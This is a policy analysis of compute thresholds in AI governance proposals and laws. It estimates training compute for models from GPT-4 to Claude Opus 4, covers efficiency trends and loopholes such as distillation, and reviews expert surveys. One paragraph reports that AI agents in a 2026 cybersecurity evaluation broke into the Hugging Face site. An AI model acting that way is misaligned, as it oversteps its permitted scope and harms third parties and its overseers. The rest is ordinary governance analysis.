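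MIRI recognises that easier monitoring is a reason for higher thresholds, but gives it little weight. Its agreement relies on registering existing chips and tracking new ones from the factory, so that few can be hidden. Tracking new chips looks feasible because only a handful of companies make the most important parts, but registering existing ones is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that, of 20.2 million AI chips produced, roughly a million may be impossible to trace to an owner from public information. Intelligence agencies can probably trace more, but a violator needs only 100 chips.

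### Far below any regulator's frontier

A common-sense objection to MIRI's limit is that no regulator considers a model at 10^24 to be at the frontier. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is ten times higher, and California's for frontier models is a hundred times higher. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates that about 30 public models were above 10^25 in April 2025, and only two were above 10^26. Legislators who had just agreed to monitor a few models would be reluctant to ban training any more like the 50 to 100 above 10^24.

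A reader who raised this objection with MIRI also suggested an answer to it, that political feasibility had determined the existing thresholds more than safety analysis had. MIRI responded that it had concentrated on the safety analysis.

Decent evidence supports half of that claim. Biden's order gave no reason for 10^26, and *Data-Centric AI Governance* calls the figure arbitrary. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that both the order and the EU's law rest on unverified assumptions, including that their thresholds separate riskier systems from safer ones. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for an American agency that would approve frontier models, took 10^26 from the order to save the agency's resources, limit the strain on innovation and focus on models that could do large-scale harm. The first two reasons have nothing to do with where danger begins, and the threshold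 excluded every model that existed at the time.

"Political feasibility" may not be the right name for those reasons. An agency with 50 staff can't examine 500 models well, however much political support it has. The EU's drafters wanted to identify the most capable models, and a reporting rule can be useful even if its line doesn't mark the start of danger. California's 10^26 and MIRI's 10^24 thresholds serve different purposes, so the gap between them doesn't mean that either is wrong.

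MIRI's safety analysis doesn't determine a specific number either. It gives good reasons to set the lines below the frontier, but how far below is a judgment. MIRI put the lower line, for monitoring, at 10^22 partly so that hobbyists would not break the rules by accident. Scher and colleagues admit that there is no political will for their agreement yet, and suggest building up to it in stages.

### The same number in CAIP's bill

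CAIP's 2024 bill and MIRI's agreement both have a line at 10^24 FLOP, but oversight begins there in CAIP's bill, whereas MIRI's agreement prohibits training above it. Scher and colleagues thank Thomas Larsen, CAIP's first director, for feedback on MIRI's agreement, though they add that the people they thank don't necessarily endorse the result.

CAIP's bill would require the developer of the hypothetical 3 × 10^24 FLOP model in its medium tier to get a permit only if the model scored at least 80% on a test. MIRI's agreement would prohibit training that model without a special exception, however low its test scores. The developer of a 5 × 10^23 FLOP model would have no duties under CAIP's bill, but would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors under MIRI's agreement.

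The amount of compute that by itself means a developer needs permission is 10^26 in CAIP's bill and 10^22 in MIRI's agreement, which is 10,000 times lower.

The argument that setting a threshold too high does more harm than setting it too low is therefore much weaker for CAIP's 10^24 than for MIRI's threshold. If CAIP's were ten times too high, officials would get less notice of a developer's progress, but the bill's other triggers could still catch a dangerous model. The same error in MIRI's would leave some runs that could produce a superintelligence outside the ban. Inspectors could still refuse to approve such a run, and the agency could pause it, but only if they recognised the danger in time.

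## Which tier real models would have fallen into

Nearly every leading language model of 2024 and early 2025 took more than 10^24 FLOP to train, and most took more than 10^25. Only one was clearly above 10^26, and Epoch AI estimated that none reached 10^27. Outsiders had to estimate most of these totals because the leading companies had largely stopped publishing them. Erben and colleagues noted in 2025 that DeepSeek was the only company with models specialised in reasoning that had shared details of its training methods or compute.

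Twelve of the fourteen models below come from a list by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources used to build AI models. The list covers models at or above 10^25 FLOP through mid-2025 and marks each of its 33 entries as high-precision, low-precision or speculative. The other two models, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, are below 10^25 FLOP, and their totals are calculated from the model sizes and token counts that Meta and DeepSeek published.

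| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis of the figure | Lines crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Estimate from hardware and training time, low precision | 10^24, 10^25 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Estimate from hardware and test scores, low precision | 10^24, 10^25 |
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | March 2024 | 1.6 × 10^25 | Estimate from test scores, low precision | 10^24, 10^25 |
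| Llama 3 70B (Meta) | April 2024 | 6.3 × 10^24 | Developer disclosed size and data | 10^24 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Estimate from test scores, low precision | 10^24, 10^25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | June 2024 | 3.6 × 10^25 | Estimate from test scores, low precision | 10^24, 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Developer disclosed size and data | 10^24, 10^25 |
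| Grok-2 (xAI) | August 2024 | 3.0 × 10^25 | Estimate from hardware and training time, high precision | 10^24, 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Developer disclosed size and data | 10^24 |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Estimate from hardware and training time, high precision | 10^24, 10^25, 10^26 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 (range 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26) | Estimate from cost, low precision | 10^24, 10^25 |
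| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Estimate from test scores, low precision | 10^24, 10^25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 2025 | No figure | Epoch infers the scale from earlier Gemini models, speculative | 10^24, probably 10^25 |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 (range 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26) | Estimate from related models, speculative | 10^24, 10^25, perhaps 10^26 |

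CAIP's 2024 bill would have classed all fourteen models as at least medium-concern on compute alone. Its compute trigger for a full licence application, 10^26, would have applied to Grok-3 and possibly Claude Opus 4. The bill's other triggers would probably have moved most of the rest into the high tier. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored about 86% on MMLU, so if the agency had put that test on its list, few of these models would have scored below the 80% threshold. Several were also among the best in the world when they came out, which alone would have put them in the high tier under the frontier clause.

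The other drafts would have treated the same fourteen models differently. Gladstone's example would have restricted Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 and banned the rest. MIRI's agreement would have prohibited anyone from training any of them, but let people keep using those that already existed. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 policy would have required approval for Grok-3 because of its compute, and for the others only if they showed dangerous abilities. Grok-3's compute was half the 10^27 threshold at which the institute later wanted a ban.

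Meta's smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train, which would have put it near the top of CAIP's low-concern tier. A 12-billion-parameter model trained on the same 15 trillion tokens would have taken 1.08 × 10^24 FLOP and been medium-concern.

### Three rows in full

Llama 3.1 405B is the easiest row, because Meta published everything the rule of thumb needs. The model uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

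6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Meta would have needed to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP. A 30% error in the compute estimate, the most that the European Commission tolerates, would not change which thresholds the model crosses.

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts with 37 billion active parameters, and it processed almost as much text:

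6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3's pre-training compute is less than a tenth of Meta's, almost entirely because each token passes through fewer parameters. Even if later training and synthetic data had tripled that total, the model would have stayed just under 10^25 FLOP.

Claude Opus 4's training compute is much harder to estimate because Anthropic published neither the model's size nor its data. Epoch started from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said cost "a few $10M's to train". At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price of $0.70 per 10^18 FLOP, $30 million buys about 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the 3.6 × 10^25 that Epoch inferred from the model's test scores. Epoch then assumed that Anthropic used somewhat more compute for Claude Sonnet 4, and that Opus 4, the larger model of that generation, took between 5 ×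 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

Epoch's single figure for Opus 4's training compute, 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, is above the 10^26 threshold. But the range runs from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, or from half the threshold to twice it, so the evidence hardly favours either side.

### Reading compute off test scores

For GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and several other closed models, Epoch inferred compute from performance. It collected test scores for models whose compute is known and fitted an S-shaped curve relating score to compute for each test. It then used each curve to find the compute that matched the closed model's score, and took the median of these estimates. Because methods improve, Epoch kept only reference models that were at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family.

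Epoch tested the method by hiding models with known compute and estimating their totals. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. When Epoch hid the Llama 3 family, the method estimated 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP for the 70B model, about three times its true total. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Qwen2.5 72B, which took 7.9 × 10^24. These estimates would have wrongly placed both models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

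Claude 3 Opus is estimated at 1.6 × 10^25, so it could easily belong below 10^25. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are more clearly above that threshold, because their estimates would have to be nearly four times too high for them to belong below it. None of the estimates is close to 10^24, so CAIP's medium-concern threshold is the only one where these errors don't put the classification of any model in the table in doubt.

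Grok-3 also fairly clearly belongs above 10^26 FLOP. A run of 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP over 100 days needs 5.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s, or about 134,000 H100 chips at 40% of their top 16-bit speed. At that speed and duration, a run below 10^26 FLOP would have used fewer than 30,000 chips, but xAI's Memphis cluster had more than 100,000.

Epoch did not try to infer compute from the scores of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, because these models do extra computation while answering, which raises their scores without additional training. Eight of the 33 entries have no figure, either for this reason or because they are video generators or models that Epoch thought too recent for the method. The figure for GPT-4.5 is also uncertain. Epoch's list gives 6.4 × 10^25, but its note on Claude Opus 4 groups GPT-4.5 with Grok-3 as a "next-generation" model of possibly similar scale. *Trends in Frontier AI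 Model Count* had two models above 10^26 in April 2025, a month before Opus 4 came out, so it must have counted a model other than Grok-3, one that Epoch's list puts below that threshold.

### How many models, and how many developers

Sorting Epoch's 33 models by the date when their developers released or announced them gives these running totals:

| | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | Mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
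| Models at or above 10^25 | 4 | 21 | 33 |
| Developers at or above 10^25 | 3 | 11 | 12 |
| Models above 10^26 | 0 | 0 | 1 or 2 |
| Developers above 10^26 | 0 | 0 | 1 or 2 |
| Models above 10^27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training compute is less clear for Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which all came out in the second half of 2025, because their developers published no totals. Grok 4 very probably used more than 10^26 FLOP, given how much its predecessor used.

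Scher and colleagues give the best figure for the 10^24 line, 50 to 100 models by mid-2025. The number of models above a lower line can grow quickly. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) found two models above 10^23 in 2017, 32 by 2022, and 127 by October 2024, plus another 94 that had probably crossed it.

The 10^25 counts could be too low or too high. Epoch named 22 further models that it believed were below the line but could not confidently rule out. Some entries may also share a training run. Kaplan's December 2026 data, described by Radar Digital in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), show almost the same pre-training loss for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic may well have built all three on one pre-trained model, but Epoch lists 3.5 and 3.7 separately. If so, the count would be lower under a law that counted training runs than under one that counted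 products.

CAIP said in 2023 that it would leave the vast majority of AI developers alone, and Larsen later described those affected as a few labs "and people working with their models". The claim holds up reasonably well for companies that train models from scratch. Twelve developers were at or above 10^25 by mid-2025. At least four more had passed 10^24: DeepSeek, Alibaba with Qwen, the Abu Dhabi institute behind Falcon, and 01.AI, whose Yi Lightning was just under 10^25. There were surely others, but even several dozen would be a tiny share of the organisations that develop AI.

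An American agency would also have had direct authority over only some of the twelve companies. Seven are American (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and Inflection), three are Chinese (ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu), and the other two are France's Mistral and Saudi Arabia's Aramco.

"A few labs" was a better description of 2023 than of 2025, though, and some of the newcomers were far from the frontier. Few people would have called Aramco, for example, a leading AI lab. Inflection reported 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for its second model, which is exactly the threshold. CNAS, a Washington think tank, expected this kind of split, forecasting that rising costs could leave only a handful of companies at the frontier, while the cost of reaching any given level of ability would fall about a thousandfold in five years.

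The agency's workload depends more on the number of models, which grew faster. Erben and colleagues wanted the EU to single out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. On Epoch's list, more than 20 models had crossed the 10^25 threshold by the end of 2024, seven months before its duties took effect.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP in training, and many of them considerably less. He added that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, made the same points that day, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. He said that keeping such figures private had competitive value but that the issue had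 become too important.

The total includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, as backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread. This rules out the explanation that Anthropic had moved most of its compute to a later stage and left it out of the count.

Vladimir Nesov, who had published estimates of his own, revised them in the same thread. He had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 series took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP to pre-train, based on 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens for each:

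6 × 650 billion × 78 trillion ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

After the disclosure, he thought 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each more likely:

6 × 450 billion × 27 trillion ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

The model shrinks by less than a third, but total training compute falls to a quarter, because a smaller model with less text per parameter needs much less text overall. Both guesses are consistent with what outsiders could observe about Anthropic's prices and chips, but one is above 10^26 operations and the other is below it.

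The disclosure matters most for the table's Claude Opus 4 row. Anthropic was discussing its 2026 models, so it did not directly correct that row. But if Epoch's figure for Opus 4 was also too high, by a factor of even 1.5, Opus 4 belongs below 10^26 and Grok-3 is the only model in the table above 10^26.

Outsiders may have overestimated compute because inferring it from test scores gives too high a figure for a developer with better techniques than the reference models had. In data that Radar Digital reported, the three Claude Sonnet models with almost the same loss scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 only 137, although GPT-4.5 had the better pre-training result. Anyone judging by the index alone would have guessed that o3 had the larger pre-training run.

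Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could be above 10^26, and probably Opus 5.5 too. His guess for Fable 5.0 was 3 × 10^26. He expected a larger Claude model in 2027 to take about 1.5 × 10^27, down from his earlier estimate of 6 × 10^27. Either figure would put it over the highest threshold in the advocates' drafts.

### The forecasts for 10^26

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected in May 2025 that 10 notable models would be above 10^26 by the start of 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. Notable models are those that were state of the art, highly cited, widely used, very expensive or historically important, and versions built on the same training run count once. The projections ranged from 10 models in the low scenario to 80 in the high scenario by the start of 2027, and from 61 to 528 by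 2030.

Epoch first projected the compute of each year's largest training run from investment, chip performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then spread the year's other models below it in roughly the pattern seen since 2010. In the median projection, the largest run grows by a factor of 4.6 each year.

That growth rate matches the record up to the date of the forecast. From GPT-4 to Grok-3, the compute used in the largest training run grew 22-fold in 23 months, or about fivefold a year. But the match depends on xAI. Without it, the largest run by February 2025 was GPT-4.5. If Epoch's figure is right, that run used three times GPT-4's compute, which is growth of about 1.8-fold a year.

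The projection for the start of 2026 was probably too high. Epoch's list had one or two models above 10^26 in mid-2025, so reaching ten would have taken at least eight more runs of that size in about six months. xAI, OpenAI and Google may have trained some of these, but Nesov thinks Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's largest release of that period, was below 10^26.

The median of 30 by the start of 2027 is doubtful for the same reason. Anthropic should have been one of the main contributors, but most of its 2026 models did not qualify. If it had three or four models above the threshold, other developers would need about 26 between them. Outsiders can't rule that out because those developers keep their totals private, but the low scenario of 10 now looks at least as likely as the median.

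The low scenario assumed that AI would disappoint and investment would level off, which did not happen. Josh You reported in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At the 2024 price of about $70 million, a 10^26 run would cost less than 1% of that quarter's spending. Anthropic could have afforded far larger runs but mostly spent the money on other things. Epoch had left better algorithms out of its projection because it had little evidence of how they would affect investment.

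A regulator planning for 30 models would have more staff than it needs if only 10 cross the threshold. Anthropic's figures suggest that some of the other 20 are among the best models available, so the lower count would not be good news.

### Tiers that rest on 10^26

CAIP's 2024 bill would work better here than most because it doesn't rely on compute alone. A Claude model trained with 7 × 10^25 FLOP would fall below the compute threshold for a full licence, but it could still enter the high tier because of its benchmark scores or its position at the frontier. The developer would have to forecast both before training.

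The 2025 bill is weaker on this point. If it covers a model only when the developer spends $1 billion on training and the model itself exceeds 10^26 operations, Anthropic would very likely meet the spending test, but most of its 2026 models would still be exempt. California's law has a similar gap. One model above 10^26 makes Anthropic a frontier developer, but the law requires a public report only for models above that threshold.

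McCandlish's more serious example was from July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. He said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the incident unregulated. Pho (2026) had reported in September, in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, that California's law did not apply. The threshold may well be the reason, but McCandlish also said that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training data, so he is not in a position to know how much compute OpenAI's models used.

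Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's bill, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for models from large developers. McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because he believes it trains more efficiently and so has more strong models between the two thresholds. If Nesov's revised figure is about right, the Opus 4 series would be seven times over the new threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act, only Congress could lower the threshold.

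backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for treaties that depend on monitoring compute, because an unmonitored cluster might already be large enough to train a frontier model. At the chip speed used above for Grok-3, 10,000 H100s would need about 290 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, and 1,000 would need about eight years. Running the chips in 8-bit arithmetic at 50% of their top speed would cut these times to about four months and three years. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the methods developed since are three times as efficient, a secret project would still need about 10^26 FLOP to match it, and would have to know those methods.

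## How well a fixed number separates dangerous models from others

Drafters who sort models into tiers by compute assume that more compute means more concern. That is reasonable for models trained with the same methods, but the methods improve every year, and some of the biggest recent gains came from work that adds little to the operation count. How quickly developers learn to get more from each operation determines how long every threshold in these drafts stays useful, and whether a secret project would need 10^26 FLOP to match a leading model or a tenth of that.

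### How a fixed line ages

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how many operations newer methods needed to match the accuracy that AlexNet, an image classifier, reached in 2012. By 2019, the number had fallen by a factor of 44. Algorithmic efficiency, the capability a developer gets per operation, had doubled every 16 months.

Language models are harder to track this way, because within a year or two the best ones answer almost everything on a given test correctly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale, on which GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. They then related each model's position to its training compute:

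capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is the gain from extra compute when the methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the methods. To isolate k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta had trained the models within each family with one recipe at different sizes. The average was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to a model's score. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed score therefore fell each year by a factor of

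exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The table applies this rate, and some slower and faster ones, to a capability that takes 10^27 FLOP today. It shows how long it would take until a developer could reach the same capability with less compute than each of the lower thresholds.

| Fall in the compute needed | Below 10^26 | Below 10^25 | Below 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By half every 16 months (Hernandez and Brown) | 4.4 years | 8.9 years | 13.3 years |
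| Twofold a year | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 10.0 years |
| Threefold a year | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| Sixfold a year (Ho and colleagues) | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| Ninefold a year (Ho and colleagues, tracking the models with the best methods) | 1.0 years | 2.1 years | 3.1 years |

In 2023, a commenter told CAIP that a safe threshold must start a thousand times too low. The commenter assumed that the compute needed to train a dangerous model would halve each year, so the threshold would last ten years. If the compute needed fell sixfold each year, the threshold would last just under four years. MIRI's safety margin assumed a threefold yearly fall.

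The exact dates are unreliable, though. Ho and colleagues give a range for the annual gain from 1, meaning no improvement, to 50. Most of the uncertainty is in k, which they estimated from only twelve models. The first two Llama families imply gains of four- or fivefold a year and the third implies about twentyfold, a difference Ho and colleagues could not explain. They also had to assume that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale, although the saving might be larger at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21.

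Progress has also been uneven. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capabilities index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when developers turned to reinforcement learning and reasoning models. The index averages many tests, a lot of them in mathematics and reasoning, so the compute needed to train a model that can help someone make a pathogen could fall faster or more slowly than the index suggests.

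A compute threshold that is right when the law passes could be ten times too high within a year or two at the faster rates, and within about four years even at the slowest rate in the table.

### What the count leaves out

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pre-training loss, about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's index of capabilities and o1 scores 142.5, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's figures. That gap is larger than the one between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, even though GPT-4.5 had a much better pre-training result. Most of o1's advantage must have come from what OpenAI did after pre-training and from o1's extra computation while answering.

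Heim and Koessler cited estimates that improvements after pre-training can help a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Fine-tuning at the time added only about 1% to the operation count, so even counting all of it would barely change the total, though the gain might match that from a fivefold increase in compute. Including later training closes the legal loophole, but the count is still a poor measure of what that training achieved. Large reinforcement-learning runs, however, do noticeably increase the total.

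Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examined four techniques developers could use to stay under a threshold. The simplest is to take a model just below the threshold and fine-tune it until the total compute would have been enough for a new model to be covered. They found that fine-tuning improves a model's general performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once it uses 14.4% as much compute as the original training. They therefore propose that regulators count fine-tuning compute when it exceeds 15% of the original.

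General performance may be the wrong measure of danger. Google made Minerva by fine-tuning an existing model on mathematical text, and its mathematics scores rose sharply for less than a tenth of the original compute. Someone who wants help with a weapon also needs a model to be good at only one subject.

Distillation, or training on a larger model's outputs, saves more compute. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest allowing for a saving of up to about tenfold when developers reuse an earlier model in this or similar ways, so a distilled model trained with 10^25 FLOP might match one that took 10^26. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their data because the final training run doesn't reflect all the compute behind them. Adding parameters to a trained model and then continuing to train it saves between 20% and 76%. With a 76% saving, a developer could use 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP for a model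 that would have taken 4 × 10^26 from scratch.

The last technique is to let the model compute for longer when someone uses it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the most efficient amount of computation per answer can make up for about 100 times less training computation. In mathematics and coding, using 100,000 to a million times that amount can make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less.

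Even at those multiples, a single answer is cheap. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^14 FLOP for an answer of 1,000 tokens. A thousand times that is 2 × 10^17 FLOP, which costs 20 cents at $1 per 10^18 FLOP. The real cost would be higher, because chips run less efficiently when they generate text than when they train a model. Somebody with a few hundred dangerous questions could still afford it, although a company with hundreds of millions of users couldn't afford it for all of them.

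The drafts and laws treat these techniques differently:

| Source of extra capability | Wording that would count it | Wording that would leave it out or is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | EU guidelines; SB 53; FRONTIER Act; MIRI's agreement, through its separate 10^23 limit for older models | CAIP's 2024 "final training run", if the later training is a separate run; Executive Order 14110 |
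| Distillation from a larger model | Aguirre's 2025 treaty proposal; RAISE Act as passed; EU guidelines, but only for generating private training data | CAIP's 2024 bill; EU guidelines, for the larger model's own training; Executive Order 14110 |
| Extra computation during use | Future of Life Institute's 2025 tiers, indirectly, through a limit on running speed | Training-compute lines in all the other drafts and laws |

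California's SB 1047 set a separate threshold for fine-tuning. A modified version of a covered model became a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. This rule would have settled who was responsible for heavily modified models, but it did not apply to models that started below the main threshold.

CAIP's wording is among the weakest here, but this matters less because the bill also has benchmark and frontier triggers. The Future of Life Institute's limit on running speed doesn't quite fit the problem either, because it would restrict a popular service that gives short answers to millions of people but permit a small cluster that spends a month on one question.

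### Hooker's objection

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker made the best-known case against these thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She questions whether training compute is a good guide to risk, expects any fixed line to become obsolete quickly, and criticises governments for choosing their numbers without evidence. Pistillo and Villalobos quote her complaint that many techniques greatly improve a model but are "completely ignored by compute thresholds", because they add nothing to the training total. They also quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who says developers benefit from getting under a threshold whether or not this makes their models safer.

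Ho and colleagues' scores give Hooker a good deal of support. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when allowed to reason at length before answering, scores 2.22, which is 0.62 points above GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 1.6 times as much compute as GPT-4. With k at 0.168, the extra compute explains 0.08 of those 0.62 points. Even if Sonnet's compute were at the top of Epoch's range, 10^26 FLOP, it would explain less than half of the difference.

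The comparison spans nearly two years, so it is weak evidence about models trained at the same time. Within one model family trained with the same recipe, larger runs produce more capable models, and Ho and colleagues found a roughly linear relationship between capability and the logarithm of compute. Hooker's objection applies when a law compares models across years or developers, as a statute with a fixed compute threshold does.

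Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misjudged what the thresholds were for. They argued that a crude measure is good enough for an initial filter, which only decides which models a developer must report and test. In their view, most AI rules should not depend on compute, and separate rules should deal with small models that are dangerous in a specialized field. They also expected better algorithms to weaken the link between compute and risk gradually, giving regulators time to adjust.

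This answers half of the objection well. If a harmless model crosses the line, the tests will show that it is harmless, and its developer will have lost some time and money. But nobody has to test a dangerous model that stays below the line, so no second stage corrects the mistake. "Gradually" is also less reassuring at sixfold a year than it was when Heim and Koessler wrote, and legislators often need more than a year to amend a law.

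The reply doesn't apply to bans such as MIRI's, in which compute alone determines what is banned. The case for those bans depends on the argument that setting a limit too low does far less harm than setting it too high.

### What experts thought in 2024

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts about this disagreement, among many others. The survey team invited 379 people, mostly from the OECD's network of AI policy experts, along with AI researchers from universities, companies and research institutes. Between mid-September and mid-October 2024, 166 took part. They rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and could skip any statement.

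Respondents were most divided over whether some thresholds should use training compute. The average score was 0.28, close to neutral, compared with 1.13 for thresholds based on capabilities. They agreed much more strongly, at 1.20, that compute alone should not determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable. Using compute to select systems for further scrutiny averaged 0.68. Overall, their views were closer to Heim and Koessler's position than to either banning systems by FLOP count or having no thresholds at all.

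The average score for further scrutiny differed by employer, at −0.17 for participants from the private sector and 0.79 for everyone else. This may be partly because companies would have to pay for the scrutiny, but they also know more about how easily a developer can cut the compute in a final run.

The experts surveyed rejected a single compute threshold, at −0.53, but they evidently don't agree that adding more would fix the problem. This matters for bills like CAIP's. Participants gave only 0.24 to having at least two thresholds. Nearly 14% said they didn't know whether there should be at least two, the highest share for any statement in the survey, and another 24% were neutral.

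In a public consultation that ran alongside the survey, 26 of 45 participants said that compute thresholds should complement other kinds of thresholds. Three thought compute was enough by itself, and four strongly opposed using it.

Schuett and colleagues call their results suggestive. They never asked participants whether thresholds were a good idea, and the wording of their questions may have implied that they were. The study's timing matters more, because reasoning models were only beginning to appear in the autumn of 2024. Participants who had seen two years of progress from reinforcement learning might have rated training compute lower.

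### Harmless models caught, dangerous models missed

Any compute threshold will cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, and moving it reduces one kind of mistake while increasing the other. The effect of keeping the threshold fixed as the technology advances is less obvious, because it depends on whether a given ability stays dangerous.

Suppose that a model's danger depends on its capability. As algorithms improve, a training run of 10^25 FLOP produces a more capable model, so more of the models above the threshold deserve scrutiny. The number of dangerous models below the threshold also grows. On this view, the main problem with an ageing threshold is that it misses these models, and the remedy is to lower it.

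A fixed threshold can also become too low if society adapts. Once companies have fixed the software flaws that last year's models could find, a model of that standard is no longer much of a threat. The number of developers who can afford a run of a given size also keeps growing, so officials spend more of their time on models that don't matter. Heim and Koessler list this among the reasons for raising a threshold, along with the possibility that models above it prove safe in practice. They don't claim to know whether the reasons for raising it will outweigh those for lowering it, and the answer probably differs from one danger to another. Companies can patch software within days, but protecting people against a new pathogen takes longer.

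For now, the larger error at a threshold of 10^24 is catching harmless models, since even MIRI did not think any mid-2025 model was dangerous in the sense it cared about. CAIP's bill would require some paperwork for such a model, while MIRI's agreement would ban it even if it were useful. Missing dangerous models would become a problem later. On the sixfold estimate, they could appear below 10^24 within four years of the first dangerous model at 10^27.

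The 10^25 line has both problems at once. It catches developers well behind the frontier, such as Aramco, and misses DeepSeek-V3.

The risk that a 10^26 threshold misses dangerous models is growing. Few models had crossed it by mid-2025, so it caused little needless scrutiny, but most of Anthropic's 2026 models were below it. If any of those models needs scrutiny, a law that relies on 10^26 alone will not require it.

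No model had reached 10^27 FLOP by mid-2025, so a threshold set there would have been useless as a trigger for testing. It has a purpose as a ban on the very largest training runs, but that assumes a developer can't build the kind of model the drafters fear with a tenth of the compute, which becomes less plausible every year.

### Counting the developer instead of the model

One response is to regulate companies based on their total spending. A developer that spends a billion dollars is worth watching regardless of which of its models cross the threshold, and CAIP moved partly in this direction in 2025 with its spending exemption. A company-wide measure also makes it pointless to split a training run in two or leave out the teacher model, since all of that spending counts. The drawback is that a small developer with good methods, or one that starts from somebody else's open-weight model,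 can have a dangerous system while spending little.

Larsen and Dean would have each company record everything its chips do, in chip-hours, and publish how much goes to each kind of work. In their example, research that makes models more capable takes 66% of a company's compute without a slowdown and 20% with one. This research includes the experiments through which companies discover better algorithms, so restricting it would address the reason fixed thresholds become outdated. A limit on individual models would let a company keep accumulating better algorithms during a slowdown.

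Larsen and Dean's scheme requires someone to decide which work counts as making models more capable, and companies would have every reason to label that work as something else. They concede that their basic method could not withstand determined cheating, but argue that further auditing could keep the error around 6%. The scheme is also designed to control a company's pace, so an official could not use it to determine which of the company's models needs a permit.

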